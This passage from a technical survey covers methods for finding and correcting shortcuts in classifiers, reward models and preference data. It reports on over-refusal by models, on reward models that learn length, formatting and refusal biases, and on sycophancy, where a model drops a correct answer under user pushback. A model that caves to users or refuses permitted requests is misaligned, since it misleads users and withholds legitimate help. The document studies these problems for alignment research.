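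Clusters can be useful even when retraining on them doesn't help. In a set of skin-lesion photographs, clusters separated harmless lesions with a brightly coloured patch in the picture from those without one. The classifier's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random malignant lesion above a random harmless one, was 0.957 overall. It was 0.922 with the patch images excluded and 0.875 on lesions that doctors had needed a biopsy to diagnose. Retraining hardly changed these figures, but a clinic that knew them could set its decision threshold more safely.

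GEORGE leaves the naming to people. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) automates it for "slices", coherent subsets of the data on which a model does badly. It embeds images in a space shared with text, clusters them by their embeddings, labels and model predictions, and uses the text embeddings to describe each cluster. In 1,235 test settings with known slices, it identified 36 per cent of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and produced the exact name in 35 per cent of settings. Some of these slices came from a misleading correlation, but others were just rare or had many wrong labels, so even a correctly named slice may have nothing to do with a shortcut.

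People also name slices wrongly. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 computer science students sets of 20 photographs, many containing an object that a model had failed to detect, and asked them to describe where the model fails. They then collected other images that fitted each description, and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 points below its accuracy for that type of object overall. The share of correct descriptions was 35 per cent for randomly chosen errors, 49 per cent for slices from the PlaneSpot algorithm and 73 per cent for slices from Domino.

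Descriptions that fitted most of the photographs were no more likely to be correct than those that didn't. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this is because the algorithms pick out the failures within a group. For example, someone who sees twenty missed trains at night might conclude that the model fails at night, even if it detects most other trains at night. Three people described each slice, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the slices.

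### Repairing slices without naming them

Rao, Han and Huang (2026), in *AIA²*, apply clustering to text and then add new examples. They join each text's embedding to the model's predicted probabilities, link similar examples in a graph and divide the graph into slices. For each slice $s$, they compare the shares of the labels, $\mathbf{q}^{(s)}$, with those in the whole dataset:

$$\text{gap}_s = \left\|\mathbf{q}^{\text{global}} - \mathbf{q}^{(s)}\right\|_1$$

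If the gap is large, the method uses a language model to rewrite the slice's hardest examples of the under-represented labels, then adds the rewritten texts to the training set. Suppose nearly all tweets about one earthquake are requests for help. The topic then predicts the label, and earthquake tweets with other labels are counterexamples. But the method needs at least one such tweet to rewrite, so it cannot break a perfect correlation within a slice.

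The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent on three datasets, with groups defined by the disaster, the company reviewed and the community targeted by hate speech:

| Dataset | JTT | GEORGE | AIA² with random slices | AIA² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumAID (disaster tweets) | 68.7 | 70.4 | 70.8 | 71.8 |
| WWW2015 (reviews) | 79.4 | 78.8 | 80.0 | 80.9 |
| HateXplain (hate speech) | 52.0 | 56.4 | 55.2 | 57.7 |

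Finding the slices instead of drawing them at random added 0.9 to 2.5 points. With a different classifier, JTT did slightly better than AIA² on HumAID (70.2 against 69.5). The slices also have no names, so a developer cannot tell whether the new examples reduced the classifier's reliance on a shortcut or on a topic that should influence the label.

### Features that predict raters' choices

Another approach starts from features that already have a meaning and tests which of them predict the label. The simplest features are single words. Counting how often each word appears can reveal that "never" is common in contradictions, but it cannot detect that an answer is long or evasive.

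*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to find broader features. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents a vector as a combination of a few features from a learned list. Here, each vector is the difference between the text embeddings of the two responses in a preference pair. The autoencoder learns 32 features for each dataset, and about four are active in a typical pair. The sign of a feature's value shows which response has more of it.

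A language model then looks at five pairs with high values of a feature and describes how the responses differ. A second model applies this description to 300 other pairs, and the method drops the feature if the two sets of values don't correlate significantly. Finally, a regression estimates whether the feature predicts the raters' choices:

$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\ell_\Delta)$$

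Here $z_j$ is the value of feature $j$ and $\ell_\Delta$ is the difference in word count. A clearly nonzero $\beta_j$ means the feature predicts choices even after accounting for length.

Movva and colleagues analysed seven datasets. The table shows some of the features they found, with the change in a response's chance of winning when it has the feature:

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate |
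|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | refuses the request | −31% |
| Chatbot Arena | uses headings, lists and bold type | +19% |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's comparisons) | expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14% |
| HH-RLHF | goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14% |
| PRISM (often about contested topics) | asserts definite opinions | −8% |
| PRISM | declines to give an opinion on controversial topics | −14% |
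| Community Alignment (varied responses from one model) | emphasizes sustainability | −34% |
| Reddit (votes on comments) | gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8% |

Each feature gives a readable name to a split between pairs in which the response with more of the feature won and pairs in which it lost. Interpreting the split still requires reading the pairs. In the case of sustainability, the examples suggest that annotators rejected responses that mentioned it because it had nothing to do with the question. Hostility to environmentalism is a less likely explanation, since 75 per cent of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model could still learn to penalize the subject even where it is relevant.

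The features capture much of what predicts the choices, but not all of it. Their average AUROC was 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a trained reward model and 0.5 for guessing. In the dataset where some annotators explained their choices, 60 per cent of the explanations matched at least one active feature, compared with 33 per cent for randomly chosen inactive features.

Movva and colleagues also swapped the chosen and rejected labels on the Arena pairs in which one response most clearly refused a harmful request and the other complied. A reward model trained on the original data scored 8.9 per cent on the safety part of RewardBench 2, where guessing scores 25 per cent. One trained after 1,000 swaps scored 46.2 per cent, with no significant loss on the rest of the test.

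They checked a related finding, that Arena voters marked down responses that avoided sexual content, by removing every pair with an explicit refusal (8.8 per cent of the data). The effect did not change.

The method has a serious gap when it comes to detecting whether agreement displaces accuracy. Movva and colleagues excluded prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics, partly because text embeddings are unlikely to encode correctness. They also note that the features correlate with choices but may not cause them, though a reward model can learn the correlation either way.

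*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) builds such features into the reward model itself. The reward is a weighted sum of feature values, $r = \sum_i z_i w_i$, so a developer can read each feature's weight and change it. One feature with a positive weight covers calculations and programming, but a developer can't tell from its name whether the model rewards correct calculations or just the appearance of technical work.

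### Descriptions proposed by a language model

Language models can also propose the features. In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (2022), GPT-3 reads five samples from each of two sets of texts and suggests how the sets differ. A second model then checks each suggestion on more samples, because many of GPT-3's 60 initial suggestions were true of the first set no more often than of the second. *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (2023) adds a statement of what the user wants to find out. A developer could apply either method to the two environments of an inferred split.

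*RewardExplainer* (2026) applies the idea to reward models. It used 50 scored response pairs to propose biases, then tested the proposals on altered responses. This produced six possible biases, including redundant elaboration, polished language and numerical statements of uncertainty. Fine-tuning on data built from these biases improved three reward models on two tests of bias and largely preserved their general ability.

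*UNMASK*, published in August 2026, goes from proposals to retraining in four stages:

1. GPT-4o reads batches of 40 training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that is true or false for any text, such as "the second sentence contains *no*, *not* or *never*". A second model checks the code, and the pipeline removes duplicates.
2. A statistical test looks for patterns that predict a label, and repeats the test on held-out examples. The odds of the label must be at least 1.5 times as high with the pattern as without it. The ten best patterns go on to the next stage.
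3. The pipeline checks whether a trained classifier relies on each pattern. It first looks at counterexamples to see whether the classifier predicts the associated label too often. GPT-4o then edits texts to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. The pattern passes if the edit lowers the probability of the associated label by more than 3 points on average and the drop is statistically significant.
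4. Each pattern that passes divides the training data into groups by label and by whether the pattern is present. The groups are then available for retraining.

A full run on MultiNLI cost less than ten dollars. A human reviewer found that 94 of 100 edits had kept the correct label.

On MultiNLI, 625 proposals led to ten patterns, including the known shortcuts of negation and shared words. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. The pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10.0, failed the test for both models. The paper takes this as evidence that a strong correlation in the data need not be a shortcut for the model. But the test had only 27 edited examples, and the average drop of 7.4 points was larger than for two patterns that passed, so the pattern may have failed only because there was too little data.

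Retraining with the discovered patterns raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 52.4 to 65.0 per cent. The best method combined the main model with a small model that received only the patterns as input, which reduced the training pressure on the main model to learn them. Retraining only the last layer on balanced groups did not help on this task.

On CivilComments, that simpler method worked best. Worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0 to 71.8 per cent for BERT and from 55.7 to 72.1 per cent for RoBERTa. The published figure for BERT with hand-labelled groups is 70.1 per cent. Six of the ten patterns contained identity terms, and together they covered all of the dataset's eight identities except male and female.

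### What discovery adds when retraining stays the same

Most comparisons in this field change the search and the retraining together. *UNMASK* includes one that changes only the search. BERT's last layer is retrained in the same way each time on CivilComments, with groups from different sources:

| Source of the patterns | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 59.0 ± 1.3 | 92.6 |
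| Words most associated with a label | 64.8 ± 6.9 | 90.4 |
| Such words after the statistical tests | 68.2 ± 0.9 | 90.5 |
| Language model proposals without tests | 65.1 ± 4.2 | 89.7 |
| *UNMASK* | 71.8 ± 1.9 | 91.0 |

Word counts with statistical tests account for about 9 of the 13 points gained, and the full search adds 3.7 points. The tests matter as much as the proposals, because untested proposals did no better than untested words and varied widely between runs.

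The second row is surprising because the ten words were all insults and covered none of the identity groups used to measure accuracy. Using equal-sized groups automatically balances toxic and non-toxic comments, which was already known to help on this dataset and probably explains part of the gain.

The ranking also depends on the retraining method. The method that did well on MultiNLI combines a model with a pattern-only model. With that method, the word list reached 69.3 per cent and the patterns from *UNMASK* reached 66.0. The *UNMASK* patterns made the model more accurate on harmless comments that mention an identity and less accurate on toxic ones. So the comparison shows that better discovery helped with one retraining method on one dataset.

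*UNMASK* also ran the first two stages on RewardBench 2, but did not test whether a reward model relied on the patterns. In the part about staying on topic, length and formatting predicted rejection. In the safety part, apologetic refusals predicted the chosen response with an odds ratio of 161. In the part about following precise instructions, none of 95 candidates passed. A simple line of code cannot recognize flattery or a subtle difference in tone, so the limits of the code matter more for preference data than for the older benchmarks.

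### Who decides that a feature is a shortcut

A model can legitimately rely on a feature that is part of the task, so not every feature it relies on is a shortcut. On CivilComments, the pattern with the largest effect in *UNMASK* was derogatory words such as "idiot". Removing them lowered the predicted probability of toxicity by 67 points. Insults are a large part of what makes a comment toxic, so most trainers would want a model to notice them. On film reviews, none of the 13 sentiment-word patterns tested passed, which *UNMASK* attributes to such words expressing what the task measures. The same explanation would apply to insults, yet they passed. Someone who knows the purpose of the task has to judge whether a feature is a shortcut.

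Reasonable people can disagree about whether a pattern in preference data is misaligned. Movva and colleagues regard the Arena votes against refusals as misaligned, and many developers would agree where the request was for help with a crime. But the votes may accurately record what the voters wanted. A developer who thinks adults should be able to request sexual fiction could keep the votes against refusing it, and might worry more about a model that refuses whenever a prompt mentions a sensitive word. Swapping the labels replaces the voters' judgement with the developer's, so it changes the goal a model learns from the data rather than revealing one that was already there. A sensible first step would be to divide "refuses the request" by type of request and decide on each type separately.

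Confident tone is harder still. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) lists overconfidence among the biases that persist in five high-quality reward models, while *RewardExplainer* lists numerical statements of uncertainty as a possible way to exploit a reward model. Both concerns can be justified. "I am 80 per cent sure" is useful if such answers are right about 80 per cent of the time, but not if the number is arbitrary. Most users want a definite answer when the facts are clear. The fault is confidence that doesn't match accuracy, and finding it requires responses that somebody has fact-checked.

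There may be no single right decision for some features. In the Community Alignment data, most annotators preferred lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18 per cent preferred paragraphs. When they fitted a separate weight for this feature to each annotator, using up to 16 of that person's conversations, their predictions of the person's other choices improved slightly. They suggest limiting this kind of personalization to low-risk matters such as formatting, because adapting to each user's political preferences could create echo chambers.

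## Splitting preference data for reward models and DPO

Once developers decide that a feature such as length is a shortcut, they can sort preference pairs into the two groups introduced earlier by checking whether the shortcut favours the chosen or the rejected response. Pairs whose responses are equal on the feature belong to neither group.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, use a simple measure of how well a feature $f$ predicts the choice:

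$$\text{Acc}_f = P\big(f(y_w) > f(y_l)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P\big(f(y_w) = f(y_l)\big)$$

Here $f(y)$ is 1 if a response has the feature, such as bullet points, and 0 if it doesn't. Ties count as half because the feature can't help predict which response won. A value of 0.5 means the feature predicts the winner no better than chance, and a value of 1 means it predicts the winner every time.

An average over the whole dataset can hide a shortcut that changes direction between topics. Suppose half the prompts are about mathematics and half about coding, and the chosen response has more bullet points than the rejected one in 80 per cent of the mathematics pairs but only 20 per cent of the coding pairs. The average is 50 per cent, which suggests no preference for bullet points. But a reward model also takes the prompt as input, so it can learn to reward bullet points in mathematics and penalize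 them in coding. Developers should calculate the measure separately for each topic.

### Why the order of the responses must be random

When the shortcut is unknown, an algorithm has to search for the split, and the way the pairs are stored can make the search fail. Preference datasets usually list the chosen response first, so the label always says that the first response won. With a constant label, the invariance condition holds for any representation and any split. A classifier that reads both responses could also learn to pick the first one every time, which would leave no errors to split by. To avoid this, developers need to swap the responses in a random half of the pairs and set the label to 1 if the first response won and 0 if the second did.

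A reward model that scores each response separately doesn't have this problem, because its loss depends only on the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. The order of the two responses matters for methods that use the label, such as those that sort examples by label within confidence bins or keep the mix of labels equal across environments.

Random swapping also makes a new useless split possible, similar to the one in which each environment is a single class. If the search puts every pair in which the first response won into one environment and the rest into the other, it violates the invariance condition as much as possible, but the environments differ only in whether the winning response was listed first. The search must therefore put a pair into the same environment whichever response is listed first. Among pairs with equal confidence, the remaining split that violates the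 condition most separates correct rankings from incorrect ones.

For DPO, an early checkpoint of the language model can serve as the reference model for the split. The starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cannot, because every response's score $s_\theta$ is zero at that point, so neither response in a pair ranks above the other. The checkpoint has to come after the model has learned the shortcut but, as with JTT, before it memorizes the counterexamples. XRM would also need little adaptation, since flipping a label means swapping the chosen and rejected responses.

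### Length and wrong labels

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites counts by Singhal and colleagues showing that the longer response is chosen in 56 to 63 per cent of pairs in open datasets. Although this imbalance is mild, reward models trained on such data develop a strong correlation between length and reward.

Whether errors can reveal a shortcut like this depends on how strong it is and how many labels are wrong. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs, raters mislabel a random 10 per cent of them, and the reference model always prefers the longer response. If the better response is longer in 600 pairs, 60 of those have the wrong label, and the model gets them "wrong" although it picked the better response. Of the other 400 pairs, 360 have the correct label, and these are the real counterexamples. The model therefore makes 420 errors, most of them informative. The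 table repeats the calculation for stronger shortcuts:

| Pairs in which the better response is longer | Errors of the length-only model | Mislabelled | Real counterexamples | Share of errors that are real counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 420 | 60 | 360 | 86% |
| 900 | 180 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 950 | 140 | 95 | 45 | 32% |
| 990 | 108 | 99 | 9 | 8% |

As the shortcut gets stronger, a larger share of the errors is noise. Mislabelled pairs outnumber real counterexamples once the shortcut is right more often than the raters, which here means in more than 90 per cent of pairs. This is a problem because a model is most likely to adopt strong shortcuts.

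Length in open datasets is a fairly easy case. In the first row, the chosen response is longer in 580 of the 1,000 pairs, which is within the reported range. A reward model that always preferred the longer response would get the other 420 wrong. Giving these errors extra weight would probably help, since a model that always preferred the better response would match 360 of the 420 labels. If the better response were longer in 950 pairs, there would be 140 errors. The ideal model would match only 45 of those labels, while a model that always preferred the shorter response would match all of them, so extra weight could replace one shortcut with its opposite. Using held-out errors, as XRM does, doesn't solve this problem because no model can predict a random labelling mistake.

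Raters' mistakes may be systematic rather than random. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces models' excessive agreement with users to a bias in how people label preference data. Suppose all 100 mistakes in the first example occur because raters like long responses. The length-only model then makes only 300 errors, and every one is a real counterexample. But the mislabelled pairs are now among those the model gets "right", so searching through its errors cannot find them, and they train it to prefer longer, worse responses.

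### Groups inferred during reinforcement learning

*Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning* (Zheng, Shen and colleagues, 2023) applies environment inference at a later stage, when a language model learns from a finished reward model. The method splits the responses the language model writes during training, not the preference pairs.

They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that includes a "critic", a network that estimates how much reward a response will earn. Zheng and colleagues added a classifier to the critic's last layer. It gives each response a probability of belonging to either of two groups, and it learns to make the groups' average returns as different as possible. (The return is the total reward for a response.) The language model meanwhile learns to earn a high return while keeping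 this difference small:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}[R] - \beta\,\text{Var}\big(R_{g_1}(\theta),\, R_{g_2}(\theta)\big)$$

Here $R_{g_1}$ and $R_{g_2}$ are the average returns of the two groups. The classifier and the language model take turns updating, so the groups can change as the responses change. The method also makes the usual penalty for drifting from the initial model stronger for responses that probably belong to the high-return group and weaker for the others.

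Zheng and colleagues tested the method with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and on summaries of Reddit posts. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the new method's response and how often it preferred the response from ordinary PPO with a fixed penalty. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Task | Full method: wins / losses | Without the group term: wins / losses |
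|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 40.4% / 25.9% | 31.1% / 30.1% |
| Helpfulness | 29.5% / 6.7% | 23.4% / 19.5% |
| Summaries | 34.1% / 17.7% | 29.3% / 24.4% |

Most of the gain came from the group term. Human judges gave similar results for the full method. Its advantage over DPO was smaller, and on harmful requests the two were about even, with the full method winning 29.6 per cent of comparisons and losing 29.5 per cent.

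The groups probably do not correspond to a shortcut. Rewards rose quickly and fluctuated a lot in the group that Zheng and colleagues call "simple", and rose slowly and steadily in the one they call "difficult". A split between easy and hard prompts would produce the same pattern. The classifier looks for anything that predicts the return, and the difficulty of the request is an obvious candidate.

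The returns are also hard to compare between prompts. The Bradley-Terry loss only compares responses to the same prompt, so it doesn't determine whether scores for cooking questions should be higher overall than scores for tax questions. A score gap between two groups of prompts can therefore be an accident of how the reward model was trained.

Even if the groups did follow a shortcut, reducing the gap might not remove the shortcut. Suppose the reward model overrates long responses, which puts them in the high-return group. The language model can then close the gap by making its other responses longer. The results are better evidence for balancing training across easy and hard prompts than for finding shortcuts in preference data.

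### Weights computed from a benchmark

Wang and colleagues' method, patterning, estimates how each preference pair in the training data affects a measured bias, then retrains the reward model with a separate weight for each pair.

The bias measure comes from RM-Bench, a reward model benchmark with 1,327 prompts. Each prompt has a correct and an incorrect response, both written in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. In "Easy" comparisons, the correct response has the more elaborate style. In "Normal" comparisons the styles match, and in "Hard" comparisons the incorrect response has the more elaborate style. Easy and Hard are the two groups described above, with style as the shortcut. A reward model that ignored style would do about equally well on all three.

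Patterning starts with an ordinarily trained reward model and samples many slightly altered versions of it. For each training pair, it checks whether the versions that do better on that pair also do better on Easy, Normal or Hard. This gives a "susceptibility", an estimate of how the loss on each part of the benchmark would change if the pair had more weight:

$$\hat\chi_{ij} = -\text{Cov}\big[\phi_i,\ \ell_j - L\big]$$

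Here $\phi_i$ is the loss on part $i$ of the benchmark, $\ell_j$ the loss on training pair $j$, and $L$ the average training loss. The covariance is taken over the sampled versions. A negative susceptibility means that more weight on the pair should improve accuracy on that part of the benchmark. The weight of each pair is then

$$\rho_j = 1 + \alpha\,\big(\hat\chi^{+}\,d\mu\big)_j$$

where $d\mu$ is the desired change in the benchmark losses, $\hat\chi^{+}$ (the pseudo-inverse of $\hat\chi$) finds the smallest reweighting that should produce it, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Wang and colleagues chose $d\mu = (2, -1, -2)$, which asks for a higher loss on Easy and lower losses on Normal and Hard. If a weight is negative, the method swaps the chosen and rejected responses and uses the weight's absolute value.

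They applied this to a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B, a language model from Google, with 74,508 pairs from Skywork, a public preference dataset. A finer version of the target sets separate goals for five categories of prompts. RewardBench 2 is a broader test of reward models. The figures are accuracies in per cent, averaged over five runs:

| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
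| Ordinary | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 77.4 |
| Patterning, three goals | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 76.0 |
| Patterning, fifteen goals | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 73.1 |

With three goals, accuracy rose by 14.2 points on Hard and fell by 14.0 on Easy, which shrank the gap between them from 45 to 17 points. Some loss on Easy is expected, because a model that scores elaborate answers higher gets many Easy comparisons right based on style alone. The smaller gap suggests the model relied less on style, but accuracy on Normal fell slightly, so it did not get better at judging content.

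The effect differed greatly between types of prompt. On chat prompts, Hard accuracy rose from 29.9 to 65.9 per cent, about the same as the new Easy accuracy of 65.5. On coding prompts, accuracy changed little. On harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, accuracy fell sharply. It dropped from 96.3 to 52.2 per cent when the correct answer was also the more elaborate one.

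Wang and colleagues traced this failure to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response was a refusal and the chosen one was at least twice as long. These pairs teach the model not to refuse unnecessarily, but they also reward length. Patterning had cut their average weight to 0.27 and reversed the labels of about a quarter of them. Resetting their weights to 1 reduced the drop from 44 points to 13 and preserved the gain on Hard. A pair can evidently exemplify both a shortcut and the intended behaviour, which a split by length alone would miss. Wang and colleagues also tried weights based only on length, but these overcorrected, leaving the model more accurate on Hard than on Easy, and did much more damage on RewardBench 2.

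The weights transferred well to other sizes of the same model. Without new susceptibility estimates, they raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points on Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 points on Gemma 2 27B. The gain was only 2.8 points on Llama 3.1 8B, which is from a different family. The weights therefore reflect both the data and how Gemma models learn from it. Transfer within a family is useful because it avoids repeating the susceptibility estimation, which took about 2,000 hours on high-end GPUs.

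Patterning cannot find an unknown shortcut, because it needs a benchmark that already measures the bias. Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench both to define the goals and to measure the result, and they consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing the settings, so neither is an independent test. To use the method against sycophancy, a developer would first have to collect comparisons in which the correct response agrees with the user and others in which it disagrees.

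Better data may also help more than new weights. Wang and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which a reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B, trained on 26 million curated pairs, scores 86.5 per cent on Hard.

### Methods that must be told the shortcut

PRISM, which Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) introduced in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, replaces the benchmark with a list of suspected shortcuts and a way to score each one. Simple rules measure length and variety of vocabulary, and GPT-4o rates features such as sycophancy from 0 to 10. The reward model then minimizes, in simplified form,

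$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - \lambda_1 K(y_w,y_l)\big) + \lambda_2\sum_j \text{corr}(r, f_j)^2$$

where $K$ is close to 1 if the two responses have similar scores on the listed features and close to 0 if they differ a lot. The first term therefore demands a slightly larger lead for the chosen response when the listed shortcuts cannot explain the choice. The second term penalizes any correlation between the reward and a listed feature $f_j$ within a batch. Since $\lambda_1$ never exceeds 0.1, the extra lead is small, and the second term probably does most of the work.

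PRISM averaged 71.0 per cent on RM-Bench, the highest in Ye and colleagues' comparison. But it scored only 46.9 per cent on Hard, where another model reached 53.0, and its Hard score was still 44 points below its Easy score. This gap remained even though PRISM's rewards had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy on the same benchmark. One possible explanation is that RM-Bench also varies Markdown formatting, which was not among the features Ye and colleagues describe. Another is that a correlation across all prompts can be near zero even if the model still prefers the longer of two answers to the same question.

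PRISM penalizes the reward's correlation with GPT-4o's ratings of helpfulness and creativity, just as it does for the other rated features. Most trainers would want a reward model to value helpfulness, so this penalty could remove part of the intended goal.

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, try to separate the shortcut from everything else in a response before training the reward model. Their method, CARD, assumes that hidden variables generate the text and only some of them are related to the shortcut. It needs a "surrogate", a label that marks the shortcut in each response, such as the response's length or whether it mentions a certain concept. An encoder compresses each text into two sets of variables. Training forces one set to be statistically independent of the surrogate, and the reward model uses only that set.

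Ng and colleagues prove that this can recover the variables unrelated to the shortcut if the surrogate affects the other variables strongly enough. They also prove a version without a surrogate, for data from several annotators whose judgements are linear in the hidden variables. This version requires every annotator to rely on all the intended features, and no shortcut can be common to all annotators. If every annotator likes long answers, for example, the method cannot distinguish length from a shared value. Their experiments tested only the version with a surrogate.

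Ng and colleagues also tested CARD on sycophancy, using a planted shortcut. The prompts stated an opinion about a factual question, and the phrase "Yes, you are right." appeared mostly in correct responses in the training data. They then varied how often the phrase appeared in correct responses in the test data. CARD's worst-case accuracy was 63 per cent, compared with 47 for an ordinary reward model and 49 for random scores. This is a clear improvement, but 63 per cent is not high, and the shortcut was a fixed phrase that is easy to mark.

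CARD also loses information about the intended feature when that feature is related to the shortcut. For example, if accurate answers tend to be longer, the variables that are independent of length cannot contain everything about accuracy. A good split can keep this information because the reward model still learns from accurate answers of every length. Adding pairs of equally good responses that differ only in the shortcut, as *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* proposes, can also keep it.

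### Sycophancy from pairs that look neutral

Splitting, reweighting and filtering all rely on some pairs contributing more to the problem than others. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where this does not seem to be true.

The study used OLMo 3 7B, an open language model whose developers released its preference data and intermediate versions. The sycophancy test used 1,000 factual questions that all the models answered correctly, and objected to each answer in 11 different ways, such as "Are you sure?" The sycophancy rate is the share of cases in which the model switched to a wrong answer.

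About half of the preference data came from a method called delta learning, which uses no judge. A large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every chosen response, and a small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected response. The larger model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the smaller one. Blank and colleagues trained OLMo on different parts of the data with DPO:

| Training data | Sycophancy rate |
|---|---|
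| Demonstrations only (before DPO) | 12% |
| Full preference dataset | 32% |
| Delta learning pairs only | 35% |
| Delta learning pairs with chosen and rejected swapped | 0.6% |

The last two rows use the same prompts and responses, so the difference must come from which model's responses count as better. Blank and colleagues trained 15 models on data from different pairs of generators and found that the ratio between the generators' sycophancy rates predicted the trained model's rate fairly well ($R^2 = 0.76$ on a logarithmic scale). Larger models were often more sycophantic, so some of this correlation may reflect other differences between large and small models.

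The pairs contain almost no visible sycophancy. Only 4 per cent of the dataset is multi-turn conversations. A text search found just 11 examples in which a user corrects a fact, and in none of them did the model give in to a false correction. Chosen responses agreed with the user slightly less often than rejected ones (5.9 against 6.4 per cent). When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a user's false claim, it was the chosen one only 10.6 per cent of the time. A developer who split the data by visible agreement would conclude that the data discourages sycophancy.

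*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* gives a different explanation, that the bias is in people's labels. Both explanations could be true of different datasets, but searching this dataset for biased labels would turn up nothing to correct.

Blank and colleagues also failed to find a responsible subset using the model's internal activity. They measured how DPO changed this activity, then scored each training pair by how closely the difference between its chosen and rejected responses matched that change. In earlier work, removing the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs had reduced a different behaviour by 63 per cent, but removing 60,000 pairs did not reduce sycophancy. They also trained on the 25,000 delta learning pairs that should have promoted sycophancy most. With OLMo's usual settings, this had the same effect as training on 25,000 random ones.

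Sycophancy rose with the number of randomly chosen delta learning pairs and reached the full dataset's level at about 75,000. Blank and colleagues conclude that developers could remove over 70 per cent of the dataset without reducing sycophancy. That follows only if the remaining pairs all come from delta learning, since the other half of the data had less than half the effect. But the result suggests that a very large number of pairs each contribute a little to sycophancy.

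This is close to a shortcut without counterexamples. In every delta learning pair, any feature that identifies the larger model's response appears with the chosen label, so no split of those pairs can separate it from quality. Counterexamples would be pairs in which a more sycophantic model wrote the worse response. Blank and colleagues suggest using generators with similar sycophancy rates, which a varied pool of models and a judge can approximate. Their evidence covers only trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and one test of sycophancy.

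### Biases from a single pair of generators

Curci and colleagues explain why a fixed pair of generators creates such shortcuts. Suppose the model that writes the chosen responses uses a feature with probability $p_c$, and the one that writes the rejected responses uses it with probability $p_r$. If they write independently, the feature predicts the label with accuracy

$$\text{Acc}_f = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

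If one model writes all the chosen responses and uses bold type in 90 per cent of them, while another writes all the rejected responses and uses it in 30 per cent, bold type alone identifies the chosen response 80 per cent of the time. More prompts do not help, because the two models still use bold type at different rates. With a pool of generators, the model that uses more bold type sometimes writes the rejected response, so the difference between chosen and rejected responses can average out. It will not average out completely if better models also tend to use more bold type.

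Curci and colleagues compared a preference dataset written by many models and ranked by a judge with versions in which a larger and a smaller model wrote all the responses:

| Chosen / rejected responses written by | Chosen response is longer |
|---|---|
| Many models, ranked by a judge | 55% |
| Qwen3-4B / Qwen3-0.6B | 82% |
| Gemma 2 27B / Gemma 2 9B | 87% |
| OLMo 2 7B / OLMo 2 1B | 48% |
| OLMo 2 32B / OLMo 2 1B | 44% |

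Length is a strong shortcut in the Qwen and Gemma pairs but not in the OLMo pairs, which have other shortcuts, such as formatting. On a set of school mathematics problems, a simple classifier used only formatting features such as bold type and hash signs, excluding length. It distinguished chosen from rejected responses with an AUROC of 83 per cent for an OLMo pair and 100 per cent for another pair of models. With perfect separation, a reference model that relied on formatting would make no errors, so methods such as JTT and XRM, which use those errors to split the data, would fail.

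Training on the original, judged dataset raised a small OLMo model's average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while training on the single-pair versions lowered it by 0.1 points on average. During training, models learned to rank the single-pair responses much more accurately than the judged ones, yet gained less on the benchmarks, as one would expect if they were learning to recognize the generator. Curci and colleagues did not test this directly by altering the formatting, and part of the difference may come from the judge's better labels.

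To separate the two explanations, they increased the number of generators to nine without adding a judge. They ranked the generators by benchmark results and always took the chosen response from a higher-ranked generator than the rejected one. Three of the four models they trained improved more on average than with a single pair. Gemma 2 2B, for example, gained 2.0 points instead of 0.8. The fourth, Mistral 7B, showed no benefit on average, and all four stayed well below the results with the judged dataset.

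## Splitting demonstration data for supervised fine-tuning

Demonstrations have no rejected response and no small set of labels, so a reference model cannot make a clear error on one, as it does when it misclassifies a bird or misranks a pair. It only assigns the written answer a higher or lower probability. The natural substitute for an error is a high loss, which means that this probability was low.

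Sorting demonstrations by loss can help only if some of them contradict the shortcut. For example, a model might learn to agree with users because most users in the data are right. If a few users are wrong and the demonstrator corrects them, those corrections are counterexamples, so a split exists. In other datasets, every answer has the unwanted trait, perhaps because a single prompt generated them all. These datasets have no split to find, so a developer has to look for the trait in the changes that fine-tuning makes to the model.

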